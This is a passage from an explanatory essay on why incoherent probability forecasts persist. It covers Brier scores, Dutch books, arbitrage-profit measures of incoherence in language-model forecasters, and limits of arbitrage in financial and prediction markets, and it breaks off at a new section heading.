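# Why incoherent probability forecasts persist, and what that means for testing AI forecasters by consistency

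## What makes a set of probability forecasts incoherent?

A probability forecast is an estimate of how likely an event is, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.3 for rain tomorrow or 0.6 for a party winning an election. Weather services publish these forecasts every day. Prediction markets produce them as prices, because a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, will now give a probability for almost any event a user describes.

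Statisticians and philosophers call a set of forecasts incoherent when the forecasts contradict one another. If a forecaster gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite, at least one of the numbers must be wrong, and we can tell this before the outcome is known. Incoherence is different from inaccuracy, as when rain rarely follows a forecast of 0.9. De Bona and Staffel note in *Updating Incoherent Credences* (2021) that psychologists have found incoherence, from slight to severe, in many settings of human judgement.

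Incoherence matters more in practice now that AI forecasts are good enough to use. In July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question over the summer of 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that this lead is far too small to be statistically significant.

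### Scoring a forecast against the outcome

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Code the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all the forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-x_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability and $x_i$ is the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

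The Brier score comes from the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) scored ten actual rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions. The original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives these forecasts 0.19. The modern score is half that, 0.095. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have done best by forecasting 0.3 every time, for a modern score of 0.21.

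Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 0.6 chance. Announcing 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while announcing 0.65 raises it to 0.2425. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) use this example in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, then replace the square with the absolute difference. Under that rule, the expected penalty is 0.48 for the honest answer and only 0.47 for the exaggerated one. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if the honest answer always has the lowest expected penalty, and the Brier score is proper.

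Calibration is a related idea. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid, calls a rain forecaster well calibrated if each probability the forecaster states matches the share of days with that forecast on which it rained. Brier made this comparison for 85 rain forecasts. Rain followed only about half of the forecasts of 0.8 or higher, so Brier suggested that the forecaster adjust the scale. Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, however. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people tell which days will be rainy.

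Both measures require the outcome, so an evaluator has to wait for it. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, a new system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after submission. It gets a provisional ranking once at least 225 of the automatically generated questions have resolved, typically after about ten days. For a question about 2028 or 2035, the wait is years, and these long-range questions are often the most important for decisions.

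Evaluators can ask about past events instead, but they often don't know exactly what was in a model's training data, and a model whose training data included the result is not forecasting. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) raise this problem in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* and add that some new kinds of question have no suitable past cases. They therefore look for a test that needs only the forecasts, such as checking whether they are coherent.

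### Coherence and the Dutch book

A set of probability forecasts assigns a probability to each event on a list. The forecasts are coherent if some single probability distribution over the possible outcomes gives every event its stated probability, and incoherent otherwise. The distribution does not have to be sensible.

Some of the resulting rules are equations. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) gives the example that the probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must add up to the probability of "rainy". Other rules only set limits, and breaches of these are harder to spot. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.8 to "warm", 0.7 to "rainy" and 0.4 to "warm and rainy". Any two of these numbers are compatible, but all three together imply that "warm or rainy" has a probability of 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 1.1, which is impossible.

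The link between coherence and betting goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Each stated probability can serve as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, with a bettor free to buy or sell tickets at that price. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. Forecasts are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them, a result known as de Finetti's theorem.

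The easier half of the theorem concerns coherent forecasts. If all the prices come from one probability distribution, each ticket costs exactly its average payout under that distribution, so any combination of purchases and sales has an average profit of zero. A combination that made money in every outcome would have an average profit above zero, so no such combination can exist.

For the other half, the bettor needs a way to exploit forecasts that break an axiom of probability. Suppose two candidates cannot both win, and the price of "one of these two wins" is lower than the sum of their separate prices. The bettor sells the forecaster the two separate tickets, buys the combined one, and keeps the difference, because the payouts cancel in every outcome. If the combined ticket costs more than the two separate ones, the bettor reverses each trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's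 *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a similar method for each axiom, and credits the half about coherent forecasts to John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955.

### The coherent set and the arbitrage profit

De Finetti also described coherence geometrically, in a result that Predd and colleagues state as their first proposition. In this description, each possible outcome is a row of ones and zeros that shows which events on the list happened. The coherent sets of forecasts are these rows and all their weighted averages, where the weights are the probabilities of the outcomes.

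For an event A and its opposite, the two possible outcomes give the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these rows, which are all the pairs of probabilities that add up to 1. If the list instead contains A twice, because two people or two websites have each given a probability for it, the rows are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the coherent forecasts are all the pairs of equal probabilities. The pair (0.6, 0.6) is therefore incoherent for A and its opposite but coherent for two forecasts of A, so an evaluator has to know how the events are related to judge coherence.

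The same approach shows how large a contradiction is. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure it by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit of total stake, or arbitrage profit. The stake of a bet is the amount that the ticket pays out. The calculation needs some such limit, since a bettor who can double every bet can double the sure profit. With $p_i$ for the stated probabilities, $b_i$ for the stake on event $i$ (negative when the bettor sells), and $M_{ij}$ equal to 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise, the arbitrage profit is

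$$\ell(p)=\max_{b}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_{i} b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i |b_i|\le 1 .$$

The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome $j$. The minimum is the profit in the bettor's worst outcome, and the maximum is taken over all ways of dividing the stake. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

If a forecaster states 0.6 for both A and not-A, a bettor can sell the forecaster one ticket on each and collect 1.20. Exactly one ticket wins, so the bettor pays out 1.00 and keeps 0.20. Dividing that by the total stake of 2 gives an arbitrage profit of 0.10 per unit staked.

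Now suppose the same event has a probability of 0.55 in one place and 0.65 in another. This breaks the law of one price, which requires the same claim to have the same price everywhere. The bettor buys at 0.55, sells at 0.65 and keeps 0.10 whether or not the event happens. The total stake is again 2, so the arbitrage profit is 0.10/2 = 0.05.

There is a second way to reach these figures, and it involves no betting. Find the coherent forecast for which the largest gap between any stated probability and its coherent counterpart is as small as possible. That gap equals the arbitrage profit:

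$$\ell(p)=\min_{q\ \text{coherent}}\ \max_i\ |q_i-p_i| .$$

The nearest coherent pair for A and not-A is (0.5, 0.5), which differs from each stated number by 0.10. For the two quotations, the nearest coherent pair is (0.6, 0.6), which differs from each by 0.05.

To see why the two calculations agree, suppose an opponent of the bettor chooses the probabilities of the outcomes, which determine a coherent forecast $q$. The bettor's expected profit is then the sum of $b_i(q_i-p_i)$. If the opponent chooses first, the bettor does best to stake the whole unit on the event with the widest gap between $q_i$ and $p_i$, so the opponent chooses the $q$ that makes the widest gap as small as possible. If the bettor chooses first, the most the bettor can secure is the guaranteed profit in the linear program. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that these two values are equal.

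The figure for incoherence depends on how the bets are limited, so it means little unless the limit is stated. De Bona and Staffel explain that if the rule caps each bet at 1, instead of the total, the sure profit equals the sum of the gaps to the nearest coherent forecast. The pair (0.6, 0.6) for A and not-A would then score 0.20. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, had earlier divided the sure loss by the amount that either the bookmaker or the gambler puts at risk, and Paleka and colleagues use a logarithmic version.

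Andrews and Sarkar applied their measure to forecasts of stock returns, scaled by each stock's recent volatility. In one especially incoherent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. A bettor who spreads one unit of stake evenly over the three events is guaranteed a profit of a third of that difference, about 0.011. Across fifteen models, the average arbitrage profit ran from 0.002 to 0.199. Rounding cannot explain even the lowest average, because the models had to answer to four decimal places, which adds at most 0.00005. The same procedure gave averages of 0.007 to 0.008 for returns two, five and ten years ahead, for which Brier scores will not be available for a long time.

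Terrible forecasts can still have an arbitrage profit of zero. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but coherent. A low arbitrage profit may also mean only that the evaluator asked few related questions, because adding events to the list can raise the profit but never lower it.

### Noise, contradiction and disagreement

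Two numbers that conflict on paper may have quite different origins, and "persist" means something different for each.

Language models usually generate answers with some randomness, so the same question can get 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Paleka and colleagues do not consider this a reason to discard a forecaster. Such random variation averages out. Suppose a model answers 0.5 for A and 0.6 for not-A on one run, then 0.5 and 0.4 on another. Each run has an arbitrage profit of 0.05, but the averaged answers, 0.5 and 0.5, have none. Averaging the profits from single runs can therefore make a forecaster that is only noisy look inconsistent. The noise may continue however often the question is asked, but it does not keep producing the same contradiction.

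A contradiction is stable if it remains after the forecaster's repeated answers are averaged. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, each question five times, and it gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. Averaging reduced the arbitrage profit only modestly. Here, a contradiction persists if the forecaster gives the same incompatible answers when asked repeatedly, or if the contradiction is still there some months later when the evaluator asks all the related questions again. Fresh answers are needed because a change from 0.55 in January to 0.65 in March may just reflect the news in between.

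Two forecasters can disagree even if each is coherent. Suppose one gives A a probability of 0.55 and not-A 0.45, while the other gives them 0.65 and 0.35. No bettor has a sure profit against either forecaster alone, but one who can trade with both can lock in the 0.05 profit from the earlier example. The forecasters may have seen different evidence, in which case the gap doesn't indicate a fault in either. The disagreement counts as persistent if it remains after they share their evidence or, in a market, after traders who could profit by closing the gap arrive.

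All of this assumes that the questions concern the same event. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) compares contracts on the highest temperature in New York City on two prediction markets. Kalshi settles its contract with readings from Central Park, and Polymarket uses readings from LaGuardia Airport. The two places often record different temperatures, so the contracts can have different prices without violating the law of one price.

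It is also unclear which of a language model's answers count as coming from the same forecaster, because a prompt can tell the model to answer as a cautious statistician or as an excited investor. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing coherence within that role, since it is not clear that answers from different roles should agree.

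Even a stable contradiction within one role may never cost anyone money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the sure loss in de Finetti's theorem is only potential, because a clever bookmaker may never appear and the forecaster can refuse to bet. Nobody trades against the answers a chatbot gives its users. In a market, someone can earn money by removing a contradiction, yet many remain. A contradiction shows that something is wrong with the numbers, but its survival could mean either that the forecaster is a poor one or only that nobody had the means and the motive to correct it.

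## Why do contradictory prices survive in financial markets?

In textbook finance, contradictory prices should not last, because traders can profit by buying an asset where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. This trade, called arbitrage, raises the lower price and lowers the higher one until they meet and the profit disappears. A Dutch book against a forecaster who never revises has no such effect on the forecasts.

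Even a simple arbitrage requires cash and can lose money. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, imagine two identical futures contracts on German government bonds, one trading in London at DM240,000 and the other in Frankfurt at DM245,000. An arbitrageur who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt should eventually earn DM5,000. But the exchanges first require deposits of DM3,000 and DM3,500, and they collect losses as prices move. If the Frankfurt price rises to DM250,000 while the London price stays the same, the arbitrageur owes DM5,000 immediately. The trade is now more attractive because the gap has doubled, but an arbitrageur who cannot find the cash has to close it at a loss.

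The textbook claim therefore assumes that arbitrageurs have as much capital as the trade may demand, that they can ignore whatever happens before the prices meet, that trading costs nothing, and that somebody is watching both prices. Capital, risk, cost and attention are the main limits of arbitrage, and they explain why a mispricing survives once it has started. Gromb and Vayanos (2010) survey the theory in *Limits of Arbitrage* and point out that a mispricing can start with investors' psychology or with the rules that institutions have to follow.

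### Trading with other people's money

Shleifer and Vishny's model follows one asset over three periods. The asset is worth $V$, which everyone learns in period 3, so the price is certain to equal $V$ by then. Before that, noise traders, who trade on mistaken beliefs, undervalue the asset. They are too pessimistic by $S_1$ in period 1, and in period 2 their pessimism either disappears or grows to $S_2$. Arbitrageurs know $V$ and buy the underpriced asset with money from outside investors, who do not know $V$, cannot understand the strategy and judge the arbitrageurs by their returns.

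There is one unit of the asset, so its price equals the total amount that people spend on it. Noise traders spend $V-S_1$ in period 1 and $V-S_2$ in period 2 if their pessimism deepens. Arbitrageurs start with funds $F_1$ and spend $D_1$ of them in period 1. If the price has not recovered in period 2, they spend everything they still have, $F_2$:

$$p_1=V-S_1+D_1,\qquad p_2=V-S_2+F_2$$

$$F_2=F_1-a\,D_1\left(1-\frac{p_2}{p_1}\right)$$

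The bracket is the arbitrageurs' percentage loss between the two periods, and $a$ measures how strongly investors react to it. With $a=1$, the funds shrink by the amount lost, and with $a$ above 1, investors also take money out.

Shleifer and Vishny give a numerical example with $V=1$, $F_1=0.2$, $a=1.2$, $S_1=0.3$ and $S_2=0.4$. If the arbitrageurs invest everything at the start, the price in period 1 is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. When pessimism deepens, the two remaining equations give a price of 0.764 and funds of 0.164. The arbitrageurs have lost 15% of their investment, or 0.030, and investors have withdrawn a further 0.006. The price has fallen by 0.136, which is more than the 0.10 increase in pessimism.

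The difference comes from how investors react. In the table, the other numbers are unchanged and the arbitrageurs are fully invested in period 1, when they own 0.222 of the asset.

| Investors' reaction to the loss | Arbitrageurs' funds in period 2 | Price in period 2 | Fraction of the asset they hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top the funds back up to 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.250 |
| Neither add nor withdraw ($a=1$) | 0.171 | 0.771 | 0.222 |
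| Withdraw a little ($a=1.2$) | 0.164 | 0.764 | 0.214 |
| Withdraw a lot ($a=2$) | 0.120 | 0.720 | 0.167 |

When investors withdraw their money, the arbitrageurs sell an asset they know is underpriced. At a price of 0.764, it offers a certain gain of 31% by period 3, compared with 11% for someone who bought at 0.9 and waited. The arbitrageurs are therefore least able to correct the mispricing when it is largest. The investors still have reason to withdraw, because they see only the loss and cannot tell bad luck from incompetence.

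Fear of withdrawals can widen the gap between price and value before any loss occurs, because it leads arbitrageurs to hold back cash. In the example, they keep some for period 2 if the chance of deeper pessimism is above roughly 0.35. At a chance of 0.5, they invest only 0.174 at the start, which leaves the first price at 0.874 instead of 0.9.

How much this matters outside the model depends on how quickly investors can withdraw their money and whether new money replaces it. Some funds lock investors in for a year or more, and outsiders with fresh capital could buy what the insiders have to sell, both of which would weaken the effect. Shleifer and Vishny reply that lenders can often demand immediate repayment and that outsiders rarely know a specialised market well enough to step in. They also concede that a strong reaction by investors can speed up the correction if prices recover gradually,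 because early gains attract new funds.

There is good evidence that withdrawals force arbitrageurs to sell. *Limits of Arbitrage*, a set of lecture notes (Franzoni, 2026), describes a study by Ben-David, Franzoni and Moussawi of hedge funds, which are investment funds that often borrow to trade. Hedge funds cut their US stock holdings by 12% in the worst quarter of 2007 and by 31% in the worst quarter of 2008. Withdrawals by investors and pressure from lenders explain 78% of the selling. Mutual funds, which borrow much less, barely sold. The study covers stocks in general, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often forced selling keeps two contradictory prices apart.

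### Risk, cost and attention

Even an arbitrageur with plenty of capital has to worry about the price on the day they sell. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) models a market in which each generation of traders buys when young and sells when old. The price they sell at depends partly on the mood of the next generation's noise traders, which nobody can predict. An asset that is too cheap today may be even cheaper when its owner has to sell. This noise trader risk discourages arbitrageurs, so prices can stay far from value even when the asset's payouts are certain.

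In De Long and colleagues' model, noise traders can earn more on average than rational traders because they hold more of the risk they themselves create, so they don't necessarily lose their money and disappear.

A trader who thinks an asset is overpriced faces an extra cost. Selling short means borrowing the asset, selling it, and later buying it back to return it to the lender, who charges a fee. Franzoni puts risk and this cost into one equation, adapted from Gromb and Vayanos. Asset A has an average payout of $\bar d_A$ and a payout variance of $\sigma_A^2$. Noise traders want to buy an extra amount $u$ of it. Arbitrageurs sell A short and protect themselves by buying a correctly priced asset, B, whose payout has a correlation of $\rho$ with that of A. With $\alpha$ for the arbitrageurs' dislike of risk and $c$ for the cost of selling short, the price of A is

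$$p_A=\bar d_A+\alpha\,\sigma_A^2\,(1-\rho^2)\,u+c .$$

The middle term is the arbitrageurs' reward for risk. It shrinks as B matches A more closely and vanishes when the payouts match perfectly, at $\rho=1$, but the cost $c$ remains. Two assets with identical payouts can therefore differ in price by the full cost of selling one of them short, and no arbitrageur can profit from the difference. The equation assumes arbitrageurs hold the position until the payout. If they have to close it earlier, they face noise trader risk again, even with a perfect match.

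Someone also has to find the gap, which takes time and skill. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that the cost of this work is enough to keep prices from being perfect. If prices already reflected everything that research could reveal, nobody would earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any, and prices could not reflect it. In their model, traders choose whether to pay for information, and the number who pay settles where the extra profit just covers the cost, so some mispricing has to remain to provide that profit.

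By the same reasoning, a gap must exceed a minimum size to be worth correcting. Suppose that finding a gap between two contracts takes $2,000 of a trader's time, that each pair of trades costs 1 cent, and that the trader can make 100,000 pairs of trades before the prices move. The total cost is $3,000, or 3 cents per pair, so the trader would lose money on any smaller gap. A trader who could make only 10,000 pairs would need a gap of more than 21 cents to profit. Small markets can therefore have larger contradictions than big ones, even if their traders are equally skilled.

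Traders with little capital have found a way around some of these limits. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* describes small investors who research overvalued companies and publish their findings. If the evidence convinces shareholders to sell, the price falls without the small investors having to put up much money.

### Royal Dutch and Shell

The Dutch oil company Royal Dutch and the British oil company Shell Transport and Trading combined their businesses in 1907 but kept separate shares. They split the group's cash flows 60:40, so Royal Dutch as a whole should always have been worth 1.5 times as much as Shell, but it rarely was. *Examples of Dual Listed Companies and Puzzles in Their Pricing* (2003), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports that the average gap, ignoring its direction, was 9.53% from 1980 to 1995 and 8.48% from 1996 to 2002.

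The mispricing also changed direction. De Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk (2009), in *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies*, found that between 1980 and 2002 the relative price of Royal Dutch ranged from 36% below its proper level to 20% above it, measured in logarithms.

Froot and Dabora (1998), in *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?*, looked for the cause in this and other pairs of twin shares. A twin's relative price tended to rise when the stock market where it traded most heavily rose. De Jong and colleagues later estimated that when the UK market rose 1%, Royal Dutch fell about 0.5% relative to Shell. The cash flows were the same for both shares, so news about the oil business cannot explain this pattern. Froot and Dabora also tested voting rights, exchange rates, the timing of dividends and differences in how the parent companies spent their money,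 but none of these explained the pattern. Taxes could explain some of the facts, but not all.

Neither Royal Dutch nor Shell shares were obscure or hard to trade, but an arbitrageur could not exchange one for the other and had to wait for the prices to meet. De Jong and colleagues simulated a strategy for twelve twin pairs that bought the cheaper share and sold the other short when the gap reached 10%, then closed the position when the gap fell to 5% or after one year. For Royal Dutch and Shell, the strategy opened fifteen positions. Five reached the one-year limit, three required extra cash while open, and two lost money. The average return was about 0.5% a month after trading costs. In a version that waited for a smaller gap before closing and had no time limit, one position across the twelve pairs stayed open for almost nine years.

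Unilever, another Anglo-Dutch pair, had a price gap of 10.2% in January 1980. The gap widened to 39.1% in August 1981 before narrowing to 4.9% by May 1983. A trader who bet at the start that it would narrow would in theory have made a profit by the end, but only by holding the position through large losses.

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management held the Royal Dutch and Shell trade in the summer of 1998. Thaler recounts that when the fund got into trouble that August, the gap was relatively large, which was a good reason to invest more, but the fund had to cut its position. Shleifer and Vishny had predicted this a year earlier.

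Much of the reason price gaps between twins persist is apparently that arbitrageurs don't know how long they will have to wait for the prices to meet. For shares that trade in two countries and can be converted into each other, gaps are usually below 1%, according to research that de Jong and colleagues cite. And when six pairs of twins announced plans to merge into a single share, their prices moved sharply together around the announcement. The companies still shared their cash flows as before, but arbitrageurs now had a date by which the prices would almost certainly meet.

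Attention may also have played a part. Levy and Yagil (2005), in *The informational content of article publication*, found that after academics published studies of the gap between Royal Dutch and Shell share prices, the prices gradually moved closer to their theoretical relationship over nine years. Other things changed during those years, so the timing alone doesn't prove that traders learned from the articles.

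### 3Com and Palm

A much larger contradiction appeared in the spring of 2000, and the press reported it at the time. The network equipment company 3Com owned Palm, a maker of hand-held computers. On March 2, 3Com sold 5% of Palm to the public and said that it would give the rest to its own shareholders later in the year. For each 3Com share, a shareholder would receive about 1.5 Palm shares and keep a claim on everything else 3Com owned, including more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

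Palm closed its first day at $95.06. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least $145, but it closed at $81.81, down from $104.13 the day before. Lamont and Thaler (2003) calculate in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* that these prices implied a value of about −$22 billion for the rest of 3Com. Newspapers explained the mistake the next day, but it lasted 47 trading days and disappeared only the day after 3Com announced when it would hand out the remaining Palm shares.

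The trade was to buy 3Com and sell Palm short. It was less risky than the trade in twin shares because it had an end date, when 3Com planned to hand out its Palm shares, although 3Com could still have cancelled. But Palm shares were hard to borrow. Only 5% of the company was trading, and much of that belonged to individual investors, whose brokers rarely lend out their shares. By mid-March short sellers had borrowed and sold 19% of the publicly traded shares. The figure eventually reached 148%. It can exceed 100% because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. The price gap narrowed as short sellers were able to borrow more shares.

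Lamont and Thaler used options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price, to estimate the cost of selling Palm short. Buying an option to sell Palm and selling an option to buy it at the same price has nearly the same payoff as a short sale. On March 17, Palm shares cost $55.25, while a short position built from options expiring in November implied a price of only $39.12. A trader would have been indifferent between shorting the shares and using the options only if he expected shorting the shares to cost 29% of their price over eight months. Lenders' fees, at up to 35% a year in July, were not high enough to account for this. A short seller also had to find a lender, post more cash if Palm rose, and risk having the lender ask for the shares back.

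The options also helped to show whether 3Com was too cheap or Palm too expensive, which the two share prices alone could not show. On March 17, 3Com's share price of $69 implied that Palm was worth at most about $45, since the rest of 3Com could not be worth less than nothing. Investors could get almost the same exposure to Palm through options for $42.62. Both figures were well below Palm's share price of $55.25, so Lamont and Thaler conclude that Palm was overpriced.

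### Are such cases too rare or too costly to matter?

Defenders of efficient markets can reasonably cite the economist Eugene Fama, who regards a market as efficient if prices are wrong by no more than the cost of gathering information and trading on it. Palm roughly meets this standard, because most people who saw the mistake could not make money from it. The same defence may cover the twin shares. *The Characteristics and Trading Behaviour of Dual-Listed Companies* (2003) cites work by Rosenthal and Young which found that trading costs would have wiped out the profits in the 1980s. De Jong and colleagues studied more pairs over a longer period and found that, after costs, the trades earned up to almost 10% a year more than the normal reward for market risk. But the returns were at least about a third more volatile than the US stock market, even though the positions offset each other.

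Lamont and Thaler largely accept that the mispricing offered no easy profit. Lamont did make money from a few brief opportunities in the options, though probably nobody could have traded them on a large scale. But he and Thaler object that prices can be badly wrong even when nobody can easily profit from the error. At the peak, investors held $2.5 billion of Palm shares at a price that simple multiplication showed to be too high.

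Defenders can also say that such cases are rare. Lamont and Thaler found eighteen similar share sales between 1996 and 2000. Six produced a clear contradiction, all in technology companies during a boom. Most shares are cheap to borrow. When Lamont and Thaler checked 28 other companies with newly listed options, the price implied by the options averaged only 3% below the share price.

A broader sample suggests that arbitrageurs had good reason to be cautious about many apparent bargains. Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford, as summarised by Franzoni, studied 82 cases from 1985 to 2000 in which a company seemed to be worth less than its stake in another. In about 30% of them, an event such as a takeover or bankruptcy ended the trade before the prices converged. The average wait was 236 days and the longest was 2,796. Even with sixteen years of data, the evidence that betting on convergence earned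 more than a fair return was statistically weak.

The rarity of these cases is only limited reassurance about other prices, because economists can prove a contradiction only where two assets have a known relationship, and few do. Prices of such assets should also be the easiest to get right. Lamont and Thaler argue that if arbitrage can fail there, we have little reason to trust it to correct the price of an ordinary share, whose true value nobody can look up. That seems right, although we can't estimate how often ordinary prices are wrong from six cases in one boom.

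If a gap between two prices for the same claim lasts, we can infer that correcting it isn't worth the risk, capital and search effort for the people who know about it and are able to trade. We can also infer that at least one price is wrong, by 0.05 or more in the earlier example of 0.55 and 0.65. But the correct price could be 0.55, 0.65, something in between or even 0.90, and we can't tell which from the gap alone. To find out which price is wrong, we need other evidence, like the evidence Lamont and Thaler used for Palm.

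## How large and how lasting are contradictions in prediction markets?

Prediction market prices are the financial prices most like AI forecasts, because people read them as probabilities. A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens, and the matching No contract pays $1 if it doesn't. The gap between Royal Dutch and Shell share prices could last indefinitely, but a prediction market contract ends when its event resolves, and prices for the same claim must then meet at $0 or $1. We can therefore calculate how large a gap the wait until resolution can explain by itself.

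### The cost of waiting

Suppose a Yes contract costs $p$ on one venue and a higher price, $q$, on another. A trader can buy Yes on the first venue for $p$ and No on the second for $1-q$. The pair costs $1-g$, where $g=q-p$ is the gap, and pays 1 whatever happens. But neither venue recognises the other's contracts, so unless the prices meet early, the trader has to wait for the event to resolve to get the money back. If that money could earn a yearly return of $r$ elsewhere and the event resolves in $T$ years, the trade is worth making only if

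$$(1-g)(1+r)^T<1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad g>1-\frac{1}{(1+r)^T}.$$

If traders want a return of 5% a year, pay no fees and earn no interest on positions, a gap of about 9 cents can remain when resolution is two years away, but only about 0.4 cents when it is one month away. The 9-cent gap corresponds to an arbitrage profit of about 0.046 per unit of total stake. Traders who want 20% a year, perhaps because they are short of capital or fear that a venue will fail, would leave gaps of up to 31 cents at two years and 1.5 cents at one month.

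Some venues now pay interest on open positions, which lowers the cost of holding them until the question resolves. Kalshi pays US customers 3.5% a year on cash and positions if their average monthly balance is at least $250. Interactive Brokers' *Prediction Markets* gave a rate of 3.13% in July 2026 for contracts on the ForecastEx exchange. Polymarket offered 4% in March 2026, but only on thirteen long-dated questions, such as who will win the 2028 US presidential election. It said the aim was "to keep long-term pricing accurate".

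The table gives the largest gap, in cents, that a trader who wants to earn 5% a year would not trade on. It subtracts the interest from the 5%, and the middle column assumes that the Yes and No contracts cost about the same.

| Time to resolution | No interest | 3.5% on one venue | 3.5% on both venues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 9.3 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| One year | 4.8 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Six months | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
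| One month | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Close to resolution, fees matter more than the wait. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) gives Kalshi's standard fee as 7 cents × $p(1-p)$ per contract, rounded up. This comes to 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents, about four times the cost of waiting a month. Polymarket charged no trading fees for most of the period researchers have studied. By May 2026, however, MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet that lets people trade on Polymarket, listed a Polymarket fee of 0 to 7% on orders that accept an existing offer.

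### Gaps between venues

Some gaps are much too large for the wait for payout to explain. In *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets*, Rothschild and Pennock (2014) compared Betfair, a British betting exchange, with Intrade, an Irish one, during the 2012 US presidential campaign. On October 3, traders could buy a contract on Mitt Romney winning for 19.6 cents on Betfair and sell the same claim for 29.8 cents on Intrade. The exchanges' prices for Barack Obama were more than 5 cents apart on 64 of the last 85 days. Rothschild and Pennock estimated that a small trader's costs, including the cost of waiting, were about 3 cents in a typical case and 6 cents at most.

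Displayed prices can be out of date, so Rothschild and Pennock tested the gap by trading with their own money. On each of eight days, they randomly chose which of two sets of contracts to trade and recorded prices in both. They invested $3,686 and earned 6.38% over three months, or about 28% a year. Their trades had no measurable effect on the gap. Even after a single investment of $1,841.80, the gap returned by the end of the day.

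The exchanges displayed only part of what traders were willing to buy and sell, because new orders often appeared as soon as someone accepted the old ones. Rothschild and Pennock estimated that a trader could have earned $15,000 to $20,000 over the last few months of the campaign, compared with $1,000 to $5,000 from the visible orders alone. This was still too little to interest a large investment firm. Individuals had to worry about exchange rates and about whether Intrade would pay. Intrade froze all accounts in March 2013 and didn't refund customers until November. Betfair also barred customers in the United States, where Intrade had many of its users.

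The gap grew as the election approached, peaking at more than 23 cents on the evening of election day. It should have shrunk if waiting had been the main obstacle. A single trader may have been partly responsible. In the last two weeks, one Intrade account supplied 35% of the money backing Romney, although the same bets cost 20 to 25% less on Betfair. Rothschild and Pennock suspect that this trader wanted Romney's chances to look better. They could not observe the motive, but a trader seeking profit would have had good reason to use Betfair.

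Contradictions persisted on the newer venues that replaced Intrade. Gebele and Matthes collected 102,275 events from ten prediction markets and used language models to compare the contracts' rules. About 6% of the events had an equivalent or logically related contract on another venue. Among the thousand most heavily traded combinations, prices were typically 2 to 4% away from consistency even after trading costs. Many pairs of equivalent contracts offered a sure profit almost the whole time both were open, usually because one venue's price was consistently higher. Other pairs almost never did, because fees used up the difference.

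Contracts that appear on several venues typically stay open for several weeks. A 3-cent gap six weeks before resolution offers a return of about 30% a year, and a trader satisfied with 5% a year would accept the same gap up to seven and a half months before resolution. Many of these gaps must therefore have causes other than the ordinary cost of waiting, such as limited access to one of the venues, doubts about whether that venue will pay, or too few contracts at the quoted price.

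Gebele and Matthes also simulated a trader who always bought the pair with the highest annual return and held it to resolution. This strategy turned each dollar into about $13 over 800 days, in fifteen trades. I would not treat that as a realistic return, because a trader who picks the most extreme gaps is also likely to pick contracts that were hard to buy in quantity or that did not concern the same event.

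### When two contracts only seem to concern the same event

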